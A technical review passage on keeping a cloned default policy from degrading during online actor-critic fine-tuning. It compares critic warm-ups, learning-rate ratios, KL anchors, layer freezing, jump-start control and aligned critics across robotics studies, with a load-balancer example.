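Ramrakhya and colleagues tested a gentler way to let the actor change again in PIRLNav, their method for training a virtual robot to find objects. The robot starts in an unfamiliar house and has 500 steps to find an object, such as a bed. It sees through a camera, knows its position relative to the start, and can move forward, turn, look up or down, or stop. It receives a reward only if it stops within a metre of the object. The researchers cloned a policy from 20,000 human searches, then trained it with PPO for 300 million steps.

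For the first 8 million steps, the actor was frozen and only the critic learned. Over the next 4 million, the actor's learning rate rose from 0 to 0.000015 while the critic's fell from 0.00025 to the same value. Both rates then stayed there. If the changes were linear, the critic's rate was about 50 times the actor's at 9 million steps and 7 times at 11 million. The critic could therefore closely track the actor's first changes.

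Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained versions without some of these parts. The table gives the success rate of each in houses that it had not seen in training:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloning only | 52.0 per cent |
| Plain PPO after cloning | 53.6 per cent |
| With critic warm-up | 56.7 per cent |
| With critic warm-up and rising actor rate | 58.2 per cent |
| With critic warm-up and falling critic rate | 59.4 per cent |
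| With critic warm-up and both rate changes | 61.9 per cent |

The warm-up added 3.1 points to plain PPO, and the two rate changes together added another 5.2. How the actor was allowed to change again therefore mattered at least as much as the warm-up. The uncertainty on each score is about 1 point or less, so the main differences are probably real. The comparison also favored the simpler versions, because the researchers tried three learning rates for both plain PPO and the warm-up alone and reported the best result for each. The full method found the object more often, but plain PPO did slightly better on a score that also rewards short routes.

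These are final scores in simulation, so they leave out the failures during training that matter most on a live system. The training curves are more relevant, and they show that the full schedule, unlike plain PPO, had no significant early drop.

These step counts would take too long on a slow system. Hamadanian and colleagues' proxy makes two decisions a second. At that rate, the 8 million steps with the actor frozen would take 46 days, and the gradual release would take another 23. The full 300 million steps would take almost five years.

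Letting the actor change again may also help less when the copy is better. Reinforcement learning added 6.3 points to a clone trained on 77,000 human searches, which started at 64.1 per cent, and about 10 points to a clone trained on 20,000.

### Keeping the critic ahead of the actor

A simple model explains why the ratio of the two speeds matters. Suppose each actor update changes the true value of a state by $d$, and each critic update removes a fraction $k$ of the critic's error. If the value keeps moving in the same direction, the error settles at

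$$\frac{d}{k}$$

With $d = 1$ and $k = 0.02$, the critic is always wrong by 50. If the actor learns at a fifth of the speed, $d$ falls to 0.2 and the error to 10. Giving the critic five updates for each actor update has nearly the same effect, because the five updates together remove 9.6 per cent of the error.

Both remedies have drawbacks. A slower actor takes five times as many updates to make the same improvement. Extra critic updates take only computing time, but they reuse the same data, so the critic may overfit and still has no evidence about states the system has not visited. Zhou and colleagues made four critic updates for each actor update, with the critic's learning rate set to three times the actor's, and their policies still got worse at first.

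Researchers call this arrangement two-timescale learning. In the theory, which Konda and Tsitsiklis developed in 1999, the actor's steps become vanishingly small compared with the critic's, so the critic in effect evaluates a fixed policy. In practice, engineers choose a finite ratio of step sizes. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a critic learning rate five times the actor's when they trained language models to solve reasoning problems. They also trained the critic for two passes over each batch and the actor for one.

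Shen and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model averaged 80.9 across seven tests, with one attempt at each problem. Two methods without a critic reached 70.4 and 67.4, then got worse with further training. The team changed several things at once, including how they pretrained the critic, so the result supports the combination of changes rather than the ratio in particular. Each actor update took 27 to 40 per cent longer than with a method without a critic.

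*T1* (2026), which trains language models to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, gives more direct evidence about the ratio. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, the critic's explained variance was −39 when its learning rate was ten times the actor's, meaning that the variance of its errors was 40 times that of the returns. Doubling the ratio to 20 raised explained variance to 0.11, just enough for the critic to be of some use. The final runs used a ratio of 15. These figures measure the critic's accuracy, not how much the actor benefited.

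### Limiting how far the actor moves

A low learning rate limits how fast the actor changes, whatever the critic predicts. With Adam this limit is fairly direct, because step size hardly depends on gradient size. Engineers can also limit how much the actor's behaviour changes, since that behaviour is what users experience.

PPO's clipping limits how much the policy changes in each batch, but not the total change over many batches. Suppose the copy gives a bad action a probability of 0.01, and the critic wrongly favours it every time. If each batch raises the probability by the full 20 per cent that $\epsilon = 0.2$ allows, the probability passes 0.5 after 22 batches. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ it takes 81. The smaller value gives the critic nearly four times as long to correct its mistake, but slows real improvements by the same factor.

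**A KL penalty** limits the total change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are the same. With $\pi_0$ as the original copy, the actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\hat A(s,a)\right] - \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

The sum is the KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For fixed advantage estimates, the best policy is

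$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\hat A(s,a)/\beta}$$

A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the actor closer to the copied policy. In the earlier example, the copy gave the shortest queue a probability of 0.99 and each of the other nine servers about 0.001. Suppose one of those nine has an estimated advantage of 1 and every other server has an advantage of zero. The actor should then choose that server only 0.3 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$, 14 per cent with $\beta = 0.2$, and 96 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$.

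The calculation is the same whether the advantage is real or a mistake by the critic, so a strong penalty blocks good changes as much as bad ones. It also rules out any action the copy gives zero probability, so a copy of a deterministic rule needs some randomness before it can serve as this kind of anchor.

One solution is to weaken the penalty over time. VPT, a method Baker and colleagues introduced in 2022 for learning from videos of people playing Minecraft, multiplied the penalty's weight by a fixed factor after every update. Ramrakhya and colleagues built a version for their house searches, with a starting weight of 0.2 and a factor of 0.995. At that rate, the weight halves about every 138 updates and is below 1 per cent of its starting value after 1,000.

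This version had no critic warm-up and succeeded in 59.7 per cent of searches, compared with 56.7 per cent for the version with only a warm-up and 61.9 per cent for the full schedule. Keeping the actor near the copied policy for a while may therefore protect it about as well as training the critic first. But the VPT version also dropped PPO's entropy bonus, and that bonus alone can make a cloned policy drift, as Pramita and O'Sullivan found with their power plants.

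*ANCHOR* (2026) compares a weakening penalty with a fixed one and with none. It favours the weakening penalty, which constrains the policy most when online training begins and then leaves it room to improve. The advantage over no penalty was clearest when the pretrained policy was already good. This applies to a default policy that works well, because more performance can be lost during training.

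*Beyond Imitation* (2026) trained a navigation policy to avoid obstacles and found that it performed better without the penalty. The researchers suggest that the policy needed to change its behaviour around kinds of obstacles that were rare in its original data. They still restricted changes to the policy by using clipping and training only part of the network.

**Freezing the lower layers** keeps the part of a network that interprets its inputs. The weights in *Beyond Imitation* fall into four groups:

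$$\theta = \{\theta_{\text{enc}},\ \theta_{\text{dec}}^{\text{frozen}},\ \theta_{\text{dec}}^{\text{train}},\ \theta_{\text{head}}\}$$

The actor's layers fall into four groups. The first processes the sensor data, the second and third plan a response, and the fourth outputs the action. Only the last two groups changed during reinforcement learning. Ramrakhya and colleagues also kept their image-processing layers frozen throughout and found this more stable.

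Freezing layers gives much weaker protection than an anchor, because changing the last layer alone can change every decision. Freezing can also prevent some improvements. A network that copies the shortest-queue rule only has to identify the shortest queue. If its frozen lower layers have discarded the other queue lengths, the upper layers cannot learn to use them.

### A complete schedule for a robot hand

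*ADEPT* combines a slow actor, tight clipping and a critic warm-up in one schedule, and tests what happens without each. The robot is an arm and hand with 23 joints. An existing network could already pick up objects and move them into a given position, and the new task was to insert a peg into a board. All the learning took place in simulation, in these steps:

1. Clone the existing network for 40,000 iterations in the manner of DAgger, at a learning rate of 0.0001. The new actor receives two extra inputs, the position of the board and the force between it and the peg.
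2. Freeze the actor and train a new critic for 20 iterations, or about a million steps on each processor. The critic's learning rate is 0.00005, and it stays at that value from then on.
3. Release the actor with a learning rate of 0.00001, a fifth of the critic's, which falls gradually to zero. The clipping limit is 0.05 instead of the 0.2 used to train the original network, and the entropy bonus is a fifth of its earlier size.

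The researchers ran each version five times. The training made the task harder as the robots improved, and the table includes the number of runs that reached the final level. The success rate is the share of simulated robots that had the peg in place at a given moment.

| Version | Runs reaching the final level | Success rate | Hours to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full schedule | 5 of 5 | 46.0 per cent | 19.9 |
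| Clipping limit of 0.2 | 5 of 5 | 46.8 per cent | 17.6 |
| No cloning | 4 of 5 | 38.5 per cent | 35.2 |
| No critic warm-up | 4 of 5 | 28.4 per cent | 20.2 |
| Neither cloning nor warm-up | 0 of 5 | 26.6 per cent | – |
| Actor learning rate of 0.001 | 0 of 5 | 0 per cent | – |

The actor needed a low learning rate. At 0.001, the rate used to train the original network, every run collapsed even with cloning, a warm-up and tight clipping. The tight clipping limit made little difference to success, and runs without it were slightly faster on average. Perhaps the actor's steps were already so small that they seldom reached either limit.

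The warm-up also helped, but only when the learning rate was low. Without the warm-up, the success rate was 17.6 points lower, although the four runs that reached the final level took about as long as those with the full schedule.

A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse at the high learning rate. A penalty with $\beta = 1$ at the low rate also gave no successes in five runs. The original network could bring the peg to the board but could not insert it, so a strong penalty may have kept the actor close to behaviour that never completed the task. An operator improving a default policy that already works is less likely to have this problem.

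The comparison doesn't show how low the actor's learning rate has to be, because the two values differ by a factor of 100 and the researchers report no results in between. At the higher value, the actor's rate was also 20 times the critic's, so the collapse could be due to large steps, to a critic that learned too slowly relative to the actor, or to both.

*HuMBLE* (2026) follows a similar order for a walking robot. It starts with the critic of an earlier policy, adapts that critic while keeping the new policy fixed, then trains both with a small learning rate and a reduced entropy bonus. This suggests that the order suits more than one kind of robot, but the numbers may not transfer. *ADEPT* trained one peg-insertion policy for 3 billion steps, which would take more than 47 years at two decisions a second.

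### Keeping the original copy as the anchor

An anchor protects the default policy's behaviour only if the anchor stays the same. Suppose a penalty keeps the load balancer's timeout within 5 milliseconds of an anchor at 50, so the timeout can reach 55 at most. If the engineers retrain the anchor every night on the actor's latest decisions, the limit can rise to 60 the next day and 65 the day after. In a month the timeout could reach 200 milliseconds without exceeding the daily limit.

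*Freeze, Don't Clone* tested this difference with policies that had learned from recorded data. One of its methods, FQL, uses two networks. The first, $F$, imitates the recorded behaviour. The second, $\mu$, chooses the actions and minimises

$$-Q(s, \mu(s,z)) + \alpha\left\lVert \mu(s,z) - F(s,z)\right\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is random noise that lets both networks produce different actions in the same state. The first term favours actions with a high predicted value and the second keeps them close to $F$. With the original data gone, the researchers either froze $F$ or kept training it on the system's recent actions, which caused the collapse described earlier.

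Retraining made the anchor forget quickly. Its error on held-out original data rose sharply within the first 100,000 steps. Making the imitation loss ten times weaker or ten times stronger did not prevent the collapse. The researchers also tried stopping the imitation at different points in a run of a million steps:

| Imitation of recent actions stops | Success moving cubes | Success in robot soccer |
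|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 85 per cent | 71 per cent |
| After 200,000 steps | 71 per cent | 49 per cent |
| After 500,000 steps | 53 per cent | 50 per cent |
| After 800,000 steps | 61 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Never | 40 per cent | 19 per cent |

Freezing the anchor from the start worked best on both tasks, although freezing it late still recovered some of the lost performance. Removing the second term of FQL's loss, which ties the actor to the anchor, reduced success to zero.

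However, the frozen anchor worked only with networks that can represent several very different actions in the same state. When the researchers replaced the anchor in a related method with a simple Gaussian policy, performance collapsed. That method chooses only among actions the frozen policy proposes, so a narrow policy leaves it few options. A Gaussian copy of a timeout rule could have the same weakness if it were the only source of actions.

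*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that, in language-model experiments, periodically replacing the original reference with the current model worked better than a fixed penalty. It also worked better than a penalty whose strength fell from $\beta$ to $\beta/2$, $\beta/3$ and so on. Each replacement lets the policy move further while staying close to a model that already scores well. On a live system, engineers would need good evidence that the current policy is better before making it the new reference, or they could make a gradual decline permanent.

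If the default policy is a hand-written rule, the engineers can also use DAgger to retrain the anchor in states that only the new actor reaches, which makes the anchor a more accurate copy of the default policy. The drift occurs only when the anchor is retrained on the actor's own decisions.

### Giving the learner control as it improves

A learning rate or penalty that follows a fixed schedule changes regardless of how well the actor is performing. Small steps may not prevent a drop in performance either. In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, Wang, White and White (2025) took a nearly optimal policy for a simulated robot and the policy it became after training with SAC, then combined the two in different proportions. Both policies performed well, but a 70:30 mixture performed close to random. The direct path between two good policies can therefore pass through bad ones, even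 if the actor moves along it slowly.

They measured the damage as

$$\frac{\min(p_1, p_2, \dots) - p_0}{p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the performance of the starting policy and $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the returns during later training. A value of −0.8 means that the worst run earned 80 per cent less than the starting policy. Like the depth of the initial drop, this measure records the worst moment but not how long it lasted.

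SAC usually ended with the largest improvement, but in two of three robot tasks its performance first fell almost to the level of a random policy. More cautious algorithms largely avoided this drop but learned much more slowly. Wang and colleagues tried jump-start reinforcement learning as a compromise, a method Uchendu and colleagues had introduced to speed up exploration.

In jump-start learning, a guide policy controls the first $h$ steps of each run and the learner controls the rest. Here the guide would be the default policy or its copy. At first $h$ covers nearly the whole run, so a mistake by the learner has little time to cause further damage. Whenever recent performance is close enough to the best so far, $h$ gets smaller and the learner takes over earlier.

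It is hard to decide what counts as close enough. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a strict tolerance worked better when the starting policy was nearly optimal, and a looser one worked better when it was mediocre. Finding the right tolerance takes repeated trials, which aren't feasible on a live system. Fixed schedules for reducing $h$ did not reliably prevent a drop in performance either. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) also found jump-start learning unstable on a large maze and attributed this to the need for manual scheduling.

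Wang and colleagues' version, Automatic Jump-Start, replaces the average of the last few returns with a separate value network $F$. It learns from all the stored data, using the target

$$y = r + \gamma F(s', a')$$

where $a'$ is the action that the guide and learner together would take next. The average prediction for the starting states estimates how well the combination performs. After each run, the algorithm compares this estimate with the one for the original policy. If it is at least as high, then

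$$h \leftarrow \max(0,\ h - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \frac{2T}{j}$$

where $T$ is the length of a run and $j$ is the planned number of runs. With 500 runs of 1,000 steps, the learner gains four steps each time it passes. It could have full control after 250 runs if it passed every time.

In one task, the learner took over quickly from a mediocre starting policy, but it never controlled more than about 100 of the 1,000 steps when the starting policy was nearly optimal. Across three simulated robots and three qualities of starting data, Automatic Jump-Start improved about as much as SAC with a much smaller drop in performance, only slightly larger than that of the cautious algorithm used for the guide. The guide also kept learning, so the default policy was not fixed.

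A load balancer has no final step at which a mistake would be harmless, so its operator would need another way to limit the learner's control. The operator could give the learner a small, separate group of servers and send it more traffic only while its response times are at least as good as the default policy's. If the two policies shared servers, the learner's mistakes would lengthen the default policy's queues too. The comparison should use measured response times as well as predictions, since a value network can be wrong about a new policy in the same way as the critic. Measurements accumulate slowly when the learner receives little traffic, so even a learner that is already better would receive more only after a delay.

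## Comparisons of warmed, pretrained and untrained critics

Engineers who follow the schedule may wait a full traffic cycle, a day or a week, before the actor can start improving. Researchers disagree about whether a critic needs this preparation. In Ramrakhya and colleagues' experiments in simulated houses, warming up the critic raised the final success rate by 3.1 points, but several newer experiments found that a critic with random weights did as well as a trained one, or better. However, these experiments trained some critics offline, from a log that another policy had produced, and others online, from the results of the copied policy while that policy's weights stayed fixed.

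### Training on the copy's own results

Kernbach and colleagues gave PPO a trained critic on 15 simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pendulum to pushing objects with an arm. For each task they first trained an expert, stopping at 65 per cent of a target score to leave room for improvement. They cloned the expert, ran the clone with fixed weights, and trained a critic to predict its full returns. PPO then trained the clone and the critic until the score reached the target. The researchers counted every simulator step, including the demonstrations and the clone's trial runs.

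On average, this took 30.9 per cent fewer steps than cloning the actor alone. It took 20.5 per cent fewer than a frozen-actor schedule modelled on PIRLNav, in which PPO trained only the critic until its loss levelled off. The averages hide large differences between tasks, as these six show:

| Task | Cloned actor, new critic | Frozen-actor schedule | Critic trained on the clone's returns |
|---|---|---|---|
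| Two-legged walking | 190,600 steps | 68,600 | 56,100 |
| One-legged hopping | 87,000 | 89,000 | 30,900 |
| Reaching a point | 196,800 | 36,800 | 58,700 |
| Picking up and placing | 210,000 | 90,000 | 106,000 |
| Humanoid walking | 52,100 | 88,100 | 53,100 |
| Double pendulum | 10,900 | 12,400 | 11,900 |

On three of the 15 tasks, training with the trained critic took no fewer steps than cloning the actor alone. The worst result was on the double pendulum, where it took 9.2 per cent more steps. The other two tasks used a humanoid robot, which has far more inputs than the rest, but Kernbach and colleagues don't know why the critic didn't help.

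The frozen-actor schedule beat plain cloning on only seven tasks. The frozen period, which lasted up to 55,300 steps, counts purely as a disadvantage in this comparison, but on a live system the copied policy would be doing useful work during that time.

Both kinds of preparation train the critic on a fixed copy of the default policy, but Kernbach and colleagues kept all the data and fitted the critic to full returns. On ten tasks, they needed fewer than 3,000 steps of trial runs. Part of their advantage may come from the actor's design. After cloning, they froze its lower layers and gave the upper layers direct access to the raw inputs, which by itself cut the number of steps by 22.1 per cent. If the frozen-actor schedule ran without this design, the design alone could explain the 20.5 per cent gap.

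Kernbach and colleagues already had the expert's returns, but they collected the clone's returns because a critic has to predict the acting policy's returns. Suppose the load balancer's clone matches the rule in quiet periods, but its errors and exploration noise lower the value of every busy state by 100. A critic trained on the rule's log would overestimate busy states, so PPO would favour decisions that lead to them.

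The experiments mostly support this reasoning. In tests with trial runs of different lengths, collecting some trial data reduced the total number of steps on 12 tasks, but the benefit levelled off after a moderate amount. The three exceptions were the same three that gained nothing from a trained critic.

The learning curves also show that, with a cloned actor and an untrained critic, returns on two walking tasks fell below the expert's level during the first 200,000 steps. The trained critic reduced this drop on some tasks. But the published curves cover only three of the 15 tasks, with three random seeds each, and the paper does not report the size of the drop.

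*Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* describes a similar procedure, PORL, for SAC and a critic that predicts $Q$. PORL runs the pretrained policy with fixed weights, replaces a small share of its actions with random ones, and trains a new critic on the results. Without this warm-up, SAC did poorly and failed completely on the hardest tasks. A warm-up of 5,000 steps helped but was too short for the best results. The random actions mattered most when the pretrained policy's behaviour was narrow, as it would be for a policy copied from a rule. On the load balancer, replacing one action in ten would mean a random timeout every five seconds.

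PORL did not always prevent the initial drop. When the starting policy was weak, performance fell after the actor began to change, then recovered quickly. Raising the number of critic updates per step from 4 to 16 made the drop smaller. Adding a cloning term to the actor's loss removed the drop but could limit the final score. A version that cloned only the latest 20,000 steps improved faster at first, but its performance collapsed later, much like that of the policies in *Freeze, Don't Clone*.

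Zhou and colleagues use trial runs for a different purpose in their method, warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL). It starts with an actor and a critic trained with offline reinforcement learning. The actor controls the system for 5,000 steps, about 42 minutes at two decisions a second, while both networks stay fixed. SAC then trains both at once, starting with the stored results of those steps and without the original log. These results show the critic what the policy normally does, which helps stop the critic's overly pessimistic predictions from spreading. WSRL learned faster and reached higher scores than earlier methods, including those that kept the log.

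WSRL's warm-up only collects data, although the method is sometimes grouped with critic warm-up. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* tested WSRL with a new critic in place of the pretrained one, and it did worse than PORL on most tasks. Both methods began by running the fixed policy, but only PORL trained the critic on the resulting data before the actor could change. This is fairly direct evidence for training a new critic before the actor, although PORL's random actions may explain part of the difference.

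### Starting with a new critic

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, which used three random seeds for each task, pretrained critics did no better than random ones. The result held with 20 updates per step instead of one, and with a second algorithm. They attribute this to the pretrained critic learning the values of the pretrained policy, whereas online learning needs the values of the better policy it is heading towards.

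To test this, they trained a policy until it succeeded nearly every time and trained its critic until the predictions settled. They then compared this critic's rankings of pairs of actions with those of ten critics from successful reinforcement learners. The rankings were close but not the same. Dong and colleagues also tried three ways of improving the critic offline by training it to evaluate better actions than the policy's own, but none of them helped.

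This may explain why pretraining doesn't save time, but a warm-up has a different purpose. According to the performance-difference identity, the effect of the first update depends on the true advantages under the copied policy, not under the policy that training eventually produces. A critic that predicts the copy's results is therefore the right one for that update, though it later goes out of date.

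The experiments made a random critic less of a handicap by limiting each change to an action and by drawing half of every training batch from the original demonstrations. The second measure let the new critic learn from the pretrained critic's data straight away. An operator can easily arrange this by keeping the default policy's log in the replay buffer.

Dong and colleagues' remedy is a kind of warm-up. They train several more clones on the same data, let each one control the robot for a while, and put all the results in the replay buffer before online learning starts. The clones differ slightly, so the critic trains on more than one action in similar states. Success rates were 26 per cent higher on average than with a pretrained critic. With the total number of runs held constant, adding clones generally helped, and five gave the best results.

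Without extra clones, the remedy is the same as seeding the buffer with runs of the original policy. Extra clones would probably add less when the original policy is a fixed rule, because ten copies of the shortest-queue rule, for example, would nearly always choose the same server. Where they differed, at least one would have copied the rule incorrectly.

Li and colleagues compared the usual approach, which trains the actor and critic together offline, with their own, which clones the actor and then gives a new critic a short warm-up. They ran the comparison on 28 simulated tasks, using four algorithms and five random seeds. The warm-up usually lasted 10,000 updates on stored data, which took about 30 seconds on one processor and required no new decisions.

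The new critic often helped on difficult tasks. On one task with three cubes, the QCFQL algorithm reached a final success rate of 98.4 per cent with the new critic and 30.8 per cent with the usual approach. The two versions also differ in their actors, because the usual approach lets the critic shape the actor offline. The QC algorithm trains the actor by cloning in both versions, so it is a better test of the critic's effect. With QC, the new critic raised the final success rate on the same task from 38.0 to 68.4 per cent, but lowered it from 89.6 to 71.6 per cent on a task with four cubes.

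Li and colleagues also varied the length of the warm-up. When the critic guided the actor throughout, online training could be unstable without a warm-up, but warm-ups of different lengths, up to 100,000 updates, gave similar results. When the actor only imitated the dataset during the warm-up, longer warm-ups led to worse results, which is the most direct challenge here to training the critic first. The researchers attribute this to poor data. They say the actor stayed with the dataset's low-quality actions and the critic's predictions kept falling. This should be less of a problem with a log from a default policy that works well, and a frozen actor on a live system also collects new data.

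Most of the clones in these experiments performed very poorly. With QCFQL, their initial success rate was below 6 per cent on 21 of the 25 tasks in the main benchmark. A policy that almost always fails has little performance to lose, so these tasks can't show whether a new critic would damage a good copy. On three other tasks, where the clones started out better, the new critic gave no consistent advantage.

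The starting score would also matter on a live system. On one task with several household objects, QCFQL reached 100 per cent with either approach, but when online training began, the policy from offline reinforcement learning was already at 100 per cent and the clone was at 16.4 per cent.

Letting the critic guide the actor on stored data also means that the actor that takes control is no longer the copy the engineers tested, so they would have to repeat their checks on held-out logs and live inputs.

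### Building a critic that agrees with the copy

Instead of training a critic to evaluate the copy, engineers can construct one under which the copy is already the best policy. For a fixed critic, the policy that maximises SAC's objective is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

Yu and Zhang (2023), in *Actor-Critic Alignment for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, turned this equation around. Given a policy $\pi_0$, any critic of the form

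$$Q(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi_0(a \mid s) + Z(s)$$

makes $\pi_0$ optimal, where $Z(s)$ can be any function of the state. They discard the critic from offline training, set $\alpha = 1$, and train only $Z$ on the stored data.

In the one-state example, suppose the copy has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.1. Apart from a constant, the constructed critic is $-50(a-1)^2$. An actor with mean $m$ and spread $\sigma$ then maximises

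$$-50\left[(m-1)^2 + \sigma^2\right] + \log \sigma$$

which is highest at $m = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. The first update therefore leaves the copy alone, whereas an untrained critic would move the mean in a random direction and let the spread grow.

Agreement with the copy is not the same as accuracy. The true value in the example is $-(a-1)^2$, so the constructed critic exaggerates the cost of other actions by a factor of 50. If the best action were 1.2, the critic would still favour 1. Real rewards have to correct it, and Yu and Zhang allow for this by using

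$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi_0(a \mid s) + R(s,a)$$

during online training. $R$ starts out equal to $Z$ and learns from new data, while $\pi_0$ stays fixed and continues to discourage large departures from the copy. When they replaced $\pi_0$ with a slowly updated version of the current actor, training failed on the task they tried, at every update rate.

Yu and Zhang tested alignment on 15 datasets from three simulated robots, with five random seeds and 100,000 online steps. The datasets recorded from expert policies are the most relevant to a good default policy. The table gives the change from the starting score by the end of training, on a scale where an expert scores about 100:

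| Robot | Offline critic kept | Critic aligned with the actor |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −55.4 | −0.5 |
| Hopper | −82.7 | −0.7 |
| Walker2d | −40.5 | +1.4 |

With the aligned critic, the learning curves hardly drop at first, except on one Hopper dataset, where most other methods also drop. Across all 15 datasets, the changes totaled +278 with alignment and −70 without it.

The fixed $\log \pi_0$ term works much like a penalty for departing from the copy, so the benefit might have come mostly from this penalty rather than from the critic. Yu and Zhang checked this on one Hopper dataset by keeping the term in the actor's loss and restoring the offline critic. Performance dropped clearly, which suggests that a penalty of this strength can't make up for a bad critic. Their main comparison is with offline critics, though, so it doesn't show how alignment compares with training a critic on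 the copy's own returns.

Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, built a critic from a clone in a similar way. Their method, Q2RL, first runs the clone for a few episodes and trains a network to predict its returns, which gives $V$. It then assumes that the demonstrator chose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. Taking logarithms gives $Q$ as $\alpha \log \pi$ plus a term that depends only on the state. The average of $Q$ over the clone's own actions must equal $V$, which fixes that term:

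$$\hat Q(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \alpha \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$$

The assumption is plausible for a person who makes large mistakes less often than small ones, but not for a copied rule. Suppose the load balancer's copy gives the shortest queue a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. With $\alpha = 1$, the setting in Q2RL, the formula assigns a value of $V + 0.07$ to the shortest queue and $V - 6.72$ to each of the others. The gap is 6.8 in every such state, whether the second-shortest queue has one more job or 50 more, because it reflects how much randomness the engineers gave the copy and not the consequences of the choice.

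Q2RL keeps one version of this critic frozen and trains another, $Q_{\text{RL}}$, along with the learner. At each step the clone and the learner both propose an action. The system carries out the clone's action if

$$\hat Q(s, a_{\text{clone}}) > Q_{\text{RL}}(s, a_{\text{learner}})$$

and the learner's otherwise. The frozen critic can go out of date on a live system. If traffic becomes lighter, returns improve under any policy and $Q_{\text{RL}}$ rises with them, so the learner gets control more often without having earned it.

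Dodeja and colleagues used Q2RL to train a real robot arm on three tasks, each for up to two and a half hours. Compared with the original clones, success rates rose by a factor of 1.4 for inserting a peg, 3.75 for assembling a pipe and 2 for packing parts into a tray. An earlier method, imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning, also chooses between a clone and a learner but starts with a random critic. It matched Q2RL on the peg task when its replay buffer contained demonstrations. It never succeeded on that task without them, or on the other two tasks.

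During the peg task, the robot twice pressed so hard against the board that it shut down when running the earlier method, but this did not happen with Q2RL. Dodeja and colleagues credit the combination of the prepared critic, the choice between two policies and a cloning term in the actor's loss. Two shutdowns on one task are too few to separate the effects of these three features.

A simulated test separated the effect of preparing the learner's critic from the effect of letting the system choose between the clone and the learner. When the system had that choice, a random critic led to about the same success rate as a prepared one. Removing the choice hurt performance much more. The researchers kept the prepared critic because it made early behaviour more like the clone's, which a final success rate does not measure.

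### Comparing like with like

The experiments differ in the critic they tested, in what else restrained the actor, and in what they recorded about the early drop:

| Study | Critic and comparison | Other restraint on the actor | Evidence on the initial drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernbach and colleagues | $V$, trained on the clone's returns or new | Frozen lower layers, PPO clipping | Curves for three tasks |
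| *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* | $Q$, new, with or without warm-up | None in the basic version | Curves, with tests of two remedies |
| Zhou and colleagues | $Q$, pretrained offline, with added data | None | Curves |
| Dong and colleagues | $Q$, pretrained offline or new | Changes of at most 0.1 per action | Success curves, no separate measure |
| Li and colleagues | $Q$, pretrained offline or briefly warmed | In most versions, a penalty for leaving the clone | Curves, with start and end scores |
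| Yu and Zhang | $Q$, pretrained offline or aligned | Fixed $\log \pi_0$ term | Curves for 15 datasets |
| Dodeja and colleagues | $Q$, built from the clone or random | Choice between two policies, cloning term | Curves, and a count of robot faults |

The studies seem to conflict largely because they compare a new critic with different alternatives. Dong and colleagues and Li and colleagues compared it with a critic trained offline, whose predictions may be too pessimistic or describe the wrong policy. Kernbach and colleagues compared it with a critic trained on the copy's own results. A new critic can do better than the offline critic but worse than the one trained on the copy's results. Even the sceptical studies include some preparation, since Li and colleagues recommend a short warm-up and Dong and colleagues got their best results by running extra clones first.

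The kind of critic probably also matters. PPO needs only $V$, which a critic can learn from the copy's own decisions, whereas SAC's $Q$ critic also needs evidence about other actions. PORL's warm-up worked with a $Q$ critic and added random actions. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies compares the two kinds of critic on the same tasks, and the $V$ and $Q$ studies also use different algorithms.

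The final score and the average success rate can also fail to show the damage that a warm-up should prevent. Suppose a copied policy starts with a perfect success rate, drops to zero for the first 5,000 of a million training steps, and then recovers completely. Its final score is perfect and its average success rate is 99.5 per cent, but at two decisions a second the service was down for about 42 minutes.

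### The worst score, and when the copy is worth preserving

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, did measure the drop. They combined 21 simulated datasets with three ways of pretraining, one of which was behaviour cloning, and ran each of the 63 combinations with ten random seeds. Their measure of stability is

$$\min_n J(\pi_n) - \max\left(J(\pi_0),\ J(\pi_{\mathcal{D}})\right)$$

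where $J(\pi_n)$ is the score at each point in training, $J(\pi_0)$ is the score of the pretrained policy and $J(\pi_{\mathcal{D}})$ is the average score in the log. A value of −0.4 means that the policy at its worst scored 0.4 below the better of the two starting points, on a scale where an expert scores about 1.

The "regimes" in the title depend on which starting point is better. The table covers the 32 combinations in which the pretrained policy clearly outperformed its log, averaged over 500,000 training steps. Improvement is the best score during training minus the starting level.

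| Added to ordinary online training | Worst drop | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.399 | 0.433 |
| 5,000 steps of warm-up data | −0.394 | 0.471 |
| The old log | −0.376 | 0.421 |
| Penalties from offline training | −0.199 | 0.319 |
| Penalties and the old log | −0.124 | 0.270 |

Warm-up data gave the largest improvement, but the worst drop was practically the same as with no precaution. The penalties halved the drop but also reduced the improvement by about a quarter. If Li, Ni and colleagues had reported only the final gains, the warm-up would have looked like the best choice for a live system. Most of the damage came early. Without any additions, the average worst drop was already −0.352 after 50,000 steps.

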